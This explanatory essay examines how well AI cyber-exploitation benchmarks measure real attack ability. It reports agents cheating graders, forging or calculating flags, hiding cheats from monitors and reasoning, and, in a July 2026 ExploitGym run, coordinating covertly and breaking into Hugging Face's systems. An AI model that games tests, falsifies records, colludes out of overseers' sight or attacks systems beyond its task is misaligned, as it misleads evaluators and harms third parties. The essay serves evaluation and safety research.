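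Secret tasks lose their value anyway, so their owners could publish them once they have served their purpose. OpenAI is withholding the details of Sandbox Bench while maintainers of the affected software fix the flaws. It could then release the challenges and Astra's exploits so that outsiders could check whether the ten successes were real.

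## When agents game the test during the run

Keeping tasks secret stops a model from remembering the answers, but an agent can still look for a way around the grader during a run. Exploitation benchmarks are unusually exposed to this because the skill they measure can also help an agent cheat. An agent that gets better at finding flaws in V8 probably also gets better at finding them in a grading script, or in the software that runs the target's host and the network between the host and the grader.

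Testers add to the risk of cheating by switching off safety filters and telling the agent to attack something. The agent may then reward hack using the same techniques as an honest attack, changing only the target. For example, it might break into the machine holding the answers instead of the assigned program.

### How many graders can be fooled

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested how many graders an agent could fool if it tried. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work and told three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass without doing the task. The models could not see the grader's code but still passed 323 tasks (16%) by cheating.

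One task required a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. An agent replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines, and the grader accepted it. Another agent passed by building empty software packages with the right names. Fixing one loophole would leave the other open.

Some agents did the task honestly despite their instructions, so the researchers used a language model to sort the 4,848 runs that passed. It classed 75% of them as cheats. The researchers then checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed cheat and found no false alarms.

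*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, gives a higher figure of 409 out of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The count for the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Both papers report the same 3,632 cheating runs, so the increase probably comes from how the researchers matched runs to duplicate tasks, not from new attacks.

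None of the five is an exploitation benchmark, and the figure for such benchmarks could be lower because a grader that requires a protected flag is harder to fool than one that looks for a line of text. The audit also shows only what agents can do when told to cheat. Two government institutes have studied how often agents cheat without being told to.

### Cheating in official cyber tests

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a study by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. CAISI used a language model to search the records of its earlier agent tests, and people confirmed every successful cheat. On Cybench, agents succeeded by cheating in four runs (0.3%), three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In each, the agent found a published solution on the internet.

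On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, agents cheated in 4.8% of runs. According to CAISI, they produced the required effect on the target server without using the assigned flaw. GPT-4o, for example, overloaded a server with random data until it stopped responding. The 4.8% is a share of all runs, including failures. If only 13% of runs had succeeded, the best early result on the public CVE-Bench, more than a third of the successes would have been cheats.

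Some of these agents broke no stated rule. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that the Cybench prompt did not forbid agents to look up flags, and that the CVE-Bench prompt did not require them to use the assigned flaw. The scores were still misleading, but such runs are weak evidence that a model disregards instructions.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

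In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) directly measured newer models' attempts to cheat. It gave the models cyber tasks with a flag to find and rules about what they could attack, and did not prompt them to cheat. A language model then read the full record of each run and marked any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat in some runs.

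| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figures come from AISI's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If each model had about 475 runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be chance, but the differences between models in adjacent rows of the table could easily be. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks training methods matter a lot.

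These rates don't mean that 8 to 14% of AISI's results are false. Many attempts fail, and AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability result. It states that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has gone uncaught in its published results. (The attempts can have other costs. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes a later AISI account of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs.)

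### What the monitors miss

AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. Asking the models can't replace the monitor, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action.

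*ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of coding tasks, gives a rough idea of how much a monitor can miss. Its tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Language models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on short programming problems, but only 42 to 65% on larger software projects. If AISI's monitor had missed the same share as those monitors did on the larger projects, GPT-5.4's true rate would be between 22% and 34%. AISI's monitor may well be better, since AISI staff revised it several times and tested it on known examples.

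*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a forbidden shortcut in each task and records whether the agent uses it, so it needs no monitor. Every recorded case is genuine cheating, but the method misses agents that cheat in other ways.

### The July 2026 ExploitGym runs

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some of them for several days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Some of these then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

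*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' runs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes, so the report's finer details are less certain than its main findings.

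Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce ExploitGym's flags without an exploit. The benchmark calculates each flag from details of the task and a secret value, and OpenAI's runs used the default secret. One agent extracted a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. A correct flag is strong evidence of an exploit only if the agent can't predict it. A tester can prevent this by choosing a new random secret and keeping it from the agents.

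The agents had read about the judge in the ExploitGym paper and expected it to reject a calculated flag, even a correct one. METR understood that OpenAI had not run this judge, so the agents could have earned full credit by submitting the flags.

Although no judge existed, expecting one discouraged the agents from using the easy cheat but also gave them a reason to fake evidence of a genuine exploit. METR estimates that most of the messages sent between the evening of 9 July and the start of the Hugging Face attack were about how to make a cheat look legitimate.

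METR found some falsified output in about 7% of the records it examined. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. But OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be right if the graders use different records from those METR received. Otherwise they conflict on an important point, because a judge can't reliably assess a run from a false record.

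### Impossible tasks and rewards for cheating

The agents that exchanged messages were mostly stuck on their tasks. OpenAI found that the 198 tasks no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to exchange messages.

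Impossible tasks therefore lower the highest possible score and also give agents a reason to cheat, since cheating is the only way to earn credit on them. A model that can work for days has plenty of time to look for a way to cheat.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. Cheating increased over the training runs that led to the July models, though in most cases agents found answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

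If models are trained and tested in the same environment, as Lee and Brumley advise, training can teach a model to use a loophole in the shared grader, and the test will then reward the model for doing so. A separate grader for the test, written by different people, would be less likely to have the same loophole.

### Whether published ExploitGym scores were affected

Gaming during the run probably did not distort the May 2026 scores. The scores predate the July runs, and Wang and colleagues used a judge to check every flag. A judge with an accurate record should reject a calculated flag.

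OpenAI's own scores are harder to assess. METR's statement about the missing judge covers only the July runs, but OpenAI may have left the judge out of other runs too. If so, its scores would include flags that agents captured through the wrong vulnerability. In May, counting every flag would have raised GPT-5.5's total from 120 to 210, even without any calculated flags.

METR did not check what the July agents submitted. Many of their runs stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably before the agents submitted anything. At least one agent was close to finishing and considered the calculated flag very likely to work, but METR does not report whether the agent submitted it.

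The 198 unsolved tasks are indirect evidence that calculated flags did not add much to scores. With tens of thousands of agents on 898 tasks, the average task had more than 20 attempts. If even a fifth of the agents had received credit for calculated flags, almost every task would have counted as solved. Since 198 did not, either few agents submitted such flags or OpenAI excluded those runs from its count. If OpenAI excluded them, it presumably excluded them from its published scores too.

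This argument can't rule out a small effect, and it doesn't cover scores from other developers who run ExploitGym themselves. Each developer could settle most of the question by stating whether a judge checked the flags and whether the secret behind them was new. Without that information, OpenAI's published scores are less certain than those in the ExploitGym paper, though there is no good reason to call them fraudulent.

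### What a gamed score is worth

Suppose an agent earns 60 flags, and a reviewer finds that it calculated 20 of them. Those 20 don't show whether it can turn the assigned crashes into exploits. It might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had kept trying, so its honest score would be somewhere between 40 and 60. Counting the 20 as failures gives 40, which is a sensible figure to publish as long as readers know it is a lower bound.

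Cheating can also lower a score. METR saw agents crash or end their own runs in experiments meant to help other agents. Some of these agents might have solved their tasks if they had spent the time on them.

But a run with a void score can still provide evidence of ability. During the July runs, agents found and used previously unknown flaws in real software that other people relied on. Doing this is in some ways harder than an ExploitGym task, where the agent starts from a known flaw. Anyone who deleted the cheating runs and looked only at the remaining score would miss strong evidence that the models could be dangerous.

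How much cheating reveals about a model's skill depends on what the agent did. Searching the web for a walkthrough takes little skill, and even GPT-4o could overload a server, but finding a zero-day takes a great deal. A model that rarely cheats may be less inclined to break rules rather than less able. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview cheated least often, although it is one of the strongest models at exploitation.

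The July attack is also hard to score. Hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and some had much larger budgets than ordinary users get. The attack shows what the group could achieve under those conditions, but not how often one agent would succeed alone. Testers should therefore mark the assigned task as not passed and report the break-in separately, with the number of agents, the time they had and the flaws they found.

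### Removing reasons to cheat

Checking that every task is solvable, as BountyBench does, would remove the tasks agents are most likely to cheat on, but doing this for all of ExploitGym would be extremely difficult. OpenAI's later version has only 29 fewer tasks than the original, so it probably still contains most of the 198 unsolved ones. There seems to be no published comparison of how often agents cheat with and without these tasks, so the benefit of removing them is plausible but unmeasured.

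Removing impossible tasks would not remove all the temptation to cheat, because a solvable task that is too hard for an agent may look impossible to it. Testers can also let agents stop and explain why they think a task can't be done. *ImpossibleBench* tested an instruction allowing this, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate on short programming problems from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. It helped less on larger software projects, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. ExploitBench's prompt tells agents that they must not give up, which may encourage cheating.

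OpenAI reports a larger effect from the instructions and harness it uses in its products. In early experiments, these reduced attacks on the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym runs by a factor of more than 100. That would make testing much safer, but testers would need to check that the instructions don't make the model less persistent on legitimate exploits.

Clear rules also make cheating easier to identify. CAISI now tells agents that they may inspect the target's source code but may not look up exploits, and that an attack fails if it doesn't use the assigned flaw. CAISI reports that the new prompts reduced false alarms in its reviews, but it does not report whether agents cheated less.

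To stop agents from finding answers online, CAISI limits internet access in its cyber tests to package installation and a list of approved websites. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) instead tests agents in live hacking competitions, which have no solutions online yet. Neither approach would stop an agent from calculating a predictable flag.

### Reviewing the records

CAISI recommends having several language models review each record, with people checking the cases they flag. Its reviewers became much more accurate when CAISI gave them the intended solution. That would be hard for most of ExploitGym, where nobody has written a solution, but it could work for the kernel tasks that come with a known exploit.

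*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, counts an attempt to game the test only if the agent's commands show its purpose. Language models read every run, and people check each finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because some models reveal far more of their reasoning than others. This rule makes the counts fairer between models, but it misses cheats whose purpose isn't clear from the commands.

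### Attacking and repairing the grader

Reviewers find cheats after a run, but designers can also look for loopholes beforehand. Zhong and colleagues automated this search with three agents. A "hacker" tries to fool the grader, a "fixer" changes the grader to block the trick, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly to check that a legitimate solution still passes. The cycle repeats because closing one loophole often leads the hacker to another.

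In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors and can cheat by tampering with the timer. Known tricks worked 62% of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of known tricks fell only from 50% to 39%, while that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%.

The repairs also blocked honest work. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the final grader at first rejected every honest solution in the test because the fixer had accidentally blocked a standard function. The researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save money, and that solution didn't use the function, so it didn't reveal the error. After they had the fixer relax the faulty rules, at least 92% of honest solutions passed and the known tricks still failed.

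Zeng and colleagues improved the method by first moving the grader to a separate environment that receives only the files the agent is supposed to produce. They then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, and tested the result against stronger models. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate grader | After all repairs |
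|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with known tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the grader provided most of the protection against known tricks and hardly reduced honest success. But an agent that could read the grader's code still cheated successfully in 63% of attempts. That figure is more relevant to a public benchmark, since agents may be able to find its code or, as happened in July, its paper.

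Neither team tested an exploitation benchmark, where the method would be harder to apply. Both teams excluded tasks that their solver could not complete, because they could not otherwise check that honest solutions still passed. In ExploitGym, the same rule would exclude the unsolved tasks, on which agents seem most likely to cheat. The hacker could still attack the graders of those tasks. Before OpenAI began its July runs, an agent told to obtain a flag without an exploit might have discovered that the flags were predictable.

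## Whether scores predict real attacks

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on CyberGym, with 83.1% and 81.8%. In ExploitBench's main setup, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 V8 bugs to run its own code, and GPT-5.5 exploited none to do so. Someone who saw only the CyberGym scores would have expected the two models to be about equally useful to an attacker. The two benchmarks disagree too much for both to be good predictors of real attacks.

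### Where the tests agree and disagree

The next table adds three tests of the same models, two of them from AISI, the UK institute. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the results on AISI's expert tasks, which are standalone hacking problems of several kinds.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crash a program through a described bug | 83.1% | 81.8% |
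| AISI's expert tasks | Solve separate hacking problems | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| ExploitGym | Run code, with defences off | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 |
| ExploitBench, main setup | Run code in V8, with defences on | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones | Take over a simulated company network | 6 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |

Part of the disagreement may arise because testers used two different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, explains that some testers had an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. The 68.6% figure probably comes from the early version, because when AISI published it, no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

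CyberGym also has little room left to separate strong models. Epoch AI found about 5% of the benchmark's bug descriptions too vague, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects the real maximum is lower because the prompt doesn't make clear that only the described bug counts. Anthropic has reported that frontier models crash the program in more than 95% of tasks when any bug counts.

Crash reproduction scores therefore predict exploitation poorly among the best models. They probably predict it better among weak models, since a model that can't reach a bug is unlikely to exploit it. Xiaomi's older MiMo model, for example, scored 40% on CyberGym and close to zero on ExploitGym.

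### Combining the benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index, the Cyber ECI. It is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale even if they took different tests. The method assumes that each model has a single ability, *c*, and that its expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

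Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is its steepness, or how quickly scores rise with ability. Fitting the curves to all the known scores at once gives an estimate of every model's ability.

Because of the curve's shape, the same gap in ability can look small on one benchmark and large on another. Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and both benchmarks have a steepness of 1. The models would score 95% and 98% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, but 27% and 50% on a hard one with a difficulty of 4.

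This could explain the scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but only under some assumptions. Mythos Preview completed an average of 60% of ExploitBench's steps, and GPT-5.5 completed 27% with OpenAI's own harness. If CyberGym's maximum score is 95%, ExploitBench's curve would have to be about 12 times as steep as CyberGym's for one ability to produce both results. If the maximum for a single model is nearer 85%, it would have to be less than three times as steep. We therefore can't tell from these two models' scores whether CyberGym measures a different skill or the models are just close to its maximum score.

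On the Cyber ECI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. The evidence that it beat the trend is good, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain.

The index depends on rough inputs. Epoch AI read several scores off published charts and took others from developers' announcements. It set ExploitGym's maximum at 65%, which is probably too low, but any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. The benchmarks allow from one to 16 attempts per task. The curves can account for this as long as every model gets the same number of attempts on a given benchmark, but they can't correct for one model having a better harness than another.

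Independent testers have reached similar rankings with other methods. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on the Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. CAISI judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, probably led the open models but was significantly weaker than the best closed American ones. On AISI's separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, such as Claude Opus 4.6, but on the simulated networks it only matched the older Opus 4.5.

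This agreement is evidence that the benchmarks share a common factor and that a high score isn't just a quirk of one test. But that factor may not be the ability to attack real organisations. General programming skill, or training on hacking tasks in the usual benchmark formats, would also raise all the scores together. If nearly all the tests leave out a security team that fights back, the index won't measure how a model performs against one, however many tests it includes.

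### A different ranking on private web targets

BB Arena tests every model with the same harness on 100 private web targets. The next table compares its results of 25 November 2026 with scores from the other benchmarks. Testing conditions differ between the columns, and Xiaomi corrected some CyberGym tasks before running its MiMo models.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | BB Arena, solved of 100 |
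|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70% | – | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 78.5% | 30.3% | 12 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 94.0% | 47.9% | 17.8% | 12 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 95.1% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 6 |

BB Arena agrees with ExploitBench and ExploitGym that MiMo-V2.6-Pro is well ahead of Flash, although CyberGym puts them level.

The other models' ExploitBench scores match their results on web targets less closely. Sol scored higher than Opus 5 on ExploitBench but solved about half as many web targets. It also solved only as many web targets as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, though it is much better at exploiting memory errors. Exploiting memory errors and exploiting web applications may take different skills, since the flaws are different in nature. Sol also spent only 10 minutes on each target, compared with 24 for Opus 5, so it may have stopped too soon.

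Early stopping is an even more likely explanation for GPT-6 Sol's low score. The model came second on Vals AI's private test of finding and patching bugs, but solved only five of the web targets and spent less than six minutes on each. BB Arena recorded no refusals for it. A determined attacker could tell the model to keep going, so the score probably understates what such an attacker could do with it.

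Eleven of the 31 configurations have no rank because safety refusals stopped them on more than ten targets. The ranking therefore depends on both a model's ability and how often it refuses, which is sensible for predicting misuse by ordinary customers but not for measuring ability alone.

BB Arena's leaderboard targets are private, but its maker sells other targets for AI training. A developer that bought them could give its models practice in the same style of task, and the models' ranks would then partly reflect that purchase.

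Cost also matters to attackers, especially criminals with limited budgets, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, solved 21 targets for $33 in total, while Opus 5 solved 22 for $923.

### Simulated networks

Breaking into one program is usually only part of an attack. The intruder may then have to steal passwords, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. A cyber range tests this on a simulated network of several computers.

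AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the agent has to plan and carry out by itself. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Completing either takes planning and persistence that a single exploit may not require. But AISI acknowledges that these networks are small and undefended, and that the attacker starts with access to them.

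*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University, adds some of the missing difficulty through two sets of tasks. In the first, agents look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, knowing only each application's address. In the second, they start from an entry point and spread through eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. Some networks have anti-virus software, a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour, or honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder.

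The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. Hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. The web hints can include the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw in each, so a good part of the difficulty was finding where to attack. ExploitGym and ExploitBench don't test this step because they identify the bug for the model.

Liu and colleagues found that the agents often triggered honeypots, left warning signs, and did well on one run but badly on the next. But the agents also altered their attacks to get past defences on individual machines, and found flaws the researchers had not known about, including a zero-day in the image-generation tool ComfyUI. At that point, frontier agents were inconsistent but could still do real damage.

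Newer models succeed far more consistently, at least when no security team is working against them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way through. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

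Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on this network, and it can't show how the model would do on other networks.

The test was also easier than a real attack. Thesis9 notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions matter a great deal for estimating how often a real attack would succeed, but less for the comparison with Sol if both models worked under the same ones. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treated the result as serious and told organisations to reassess their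 resilience now.

Sol and GPT-6 Astra have enough tests in common to show how well exploitation scores predict performance on broader tasks. The FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and evasion figures below come from Irregular.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber (real software and devices) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
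| CyScenarioBench (long attack scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy | Never solved | Solved in every completed run |

The exploitation benchmarks ranked the models correctly for every broader test except evasion, where the models tied, but predicted the size of the gap poorly. Astra scored 1.3 times as much as Sol on ExploitBench and 1.4 times as much on ExploitGym, but it solved 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges and succeeded on Zero Energy, where Sol failed. A long attack can magnify a small advantage. If an attack has 20 necessary steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time.

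Ranking the models correctly is a weak test here, because most people would expect a developer's newer model to beat its older one. A more convincing test would include many models from different companies, including some models that did well on exploitation benchmarks but badly on other tests.

### Evidence from real software

Most of the public evidence from real software is about finding vulnerabilities, while the benchmarks mostly measure exploiting them. Epoch AI treats the two separately and sees a much stronger case that Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting vulnerabilities than in finding them.

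Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. As evidence on finding vulnerabilities, Epoch AI counted those publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's researchers, puts the project's total at more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

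The rise doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had its own programme for defenders. A large enough search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Measuring the new model's contribution would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget.

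The partners' reports have the same weakness, and Epoch AI warns that organisations receiving free credits are not neutral. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, but said the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did the equivalent of a year of attack testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare both observed that Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs into a serious exploit. This observation is the most relevant to exploitation scores, because ExploitBench also rewards building an attack out of smaller abilities.

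Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. That may be right, but such heavily checked code may also have had very few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little. The result is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't find serious flaws everywhere, but weak evidence about how it compares with other models.

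Over two weeks, AISI's staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real issues. This was useful defensive work, but it involved help from engineers and full access to the system, so it provides little evidence about how an outside attacker would have fared.

The Firefox experiment is the closest match between a benchmark task and a real target. In it, GLM 5.3 wrote exploits from published fixes, much as agents do in ExploitBench. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords.

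This shows that the skill ExploitBench measures can be dangerous outside the benchmark, but not whether ExploitBench scores predict success on Firefox. Testing that directly would require running several models with different scores on the same fixes, which would be fairly cheap, since GLM 5.3's exploits cost about $1,000 each.

OpenAI reports stronger results for Astra. In expert-led assessments, the model built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user to full control. But Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In Irregular's tests, Astra's browser exploit worked with the browser's content sandbox switched off. The results may differ because the experts gave Astra more time or help than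 Irregular did, or because the two organisations use "hardened" differently.

### Evidence from real attacks

Documented attacks are the most direct evidence of danger, but they are hard to connect with benchmark scores. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* points out that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyber risk mostly as hypothetical in 2025, while its 2026 edition describes real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups. People directed some of the work in those attacks, so they don't show what a model could have done alone. OpenAI's agents did break into a real company's systems in July 2026, but they worked as a large group with an unusual budget.

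Public records of misuse are also incomplete. Victims may not notice an attack or may keep it secret, and investigators can't always tell whether the attacker used AI. Even a complete record would partly reflect attackers' choices. A criminal who can buy a stolen password doesn't need a V8 exploit, however well the available models can write one.

Some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks, yet its public release led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI partly answers this by showing that the released version of Mythos Preview was considerably stronger. The public version of GPT-5.5 also differed from the one benchmarks measured. With OpenAI's default filters on, it solved no ExploitGym tasks. The lack of a catastrophe may mean that the scores exaggerated the danger, that the filters worked, or that attackers needed more time.

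Filters are less of a barrier to attacks with open models. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer and so has a reason to stress this weakness, but anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it to refuse less. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open model has now matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three ranges with stronger security than the early ones. The record of attacks with such models over the next year should be a better test of whether high scores predict real attacks than the record so far.

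### What an attack requires beyond the exploit

Exploitation benchmarks leave out several parts of an attack, starting with the choice of target. The benchmark's designers have already picked the program and usually the bug. A real attacker must decide which organisation is worth attacking and which of its systems are exposed, and may waste days on a worthless target. Hints had a large effect in AgentCyberRange, which suggests that these decisions are a substantial part of the work.

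The agent also has an exact copy of what it is attacking. Lee and Brumley supply the source code and several builds of the vulnerable version, which the agent can take apart and debug without limit. Attackers targeting company servers often have to guess the version, and an exploit written for the wrong one may crash the service and alert someone. Guessing is less of a problem with browsers, because they report their version to websites and millions of people run identical copies.

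Benchmarks don't penalise an agent for scanning every port, crashing a program a hundred times or leaving files everywhere, though any of these might get an attack detected and stopped on a monitored network. The limited evidence on stealth suggests that it has improved more slowly than exploitation. Astra scored much higher than Sol on almost everything except Irregular's evasion tasks, where the two were within a point of each other.

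Finally, a captured flag ends the task, but attackers usually want more, such as money, documents or lasting access. The ranges cover part of this, since an agent has to move between machines after it gets in. They don't test whether the agent could sell what it stole or stay hidden for months.

### Too high or too low

People who think the scores overstate the danger can point to these omissions and to the switched-off safeguards and defences. They are right that a 40% score on ExploitGym does not mean a 40% chance of breaking into a company. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* also contrasts developers' announcements of autonomous hacking with how attackers actually use AI. For an organisation that installs updates promptly and has a competent security team, the chance of a successful attack is surely much lower than the headline scores.

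Others think the scores are too low, because testers cap the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) an agent can use. In Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers explain that removing their cap would push success rates too high to estimate how long a task the models can handle. Real attackers can also use several models, step in when an agent gets stuck, and try again. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, and at that rate five independent runs would have a 67% chance of at least one success.

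Whether those retries would help in a real attack depends on whether defenders can see the failures. An attacker can develop a browser exploit on their own computer, fail 50 times without anyone knowing, and use only the version that works. A single-attempt score with a two-hour limit probably understates the danger here. On a company's network, each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice and block the intruder, so the 67% would overstate the attacker's chance of success.

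Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had warned about Mythos Preview, later wrote that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities. His *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* includes, as part of the case for the model, that the benchmarks on which it looked less impressive leave important things out. That is a fair defence, but the same reasoning applies to benchmarks on which a model looks impressive, since a test without monitoring can't show that a model would evade monitoring.

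AISI's early ranges had no active defenders. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It also planned to track how AI systems perform when they test real networks for weaknesses. Running the same models on a range with and without defenders would show how much defenders reduce high scores.
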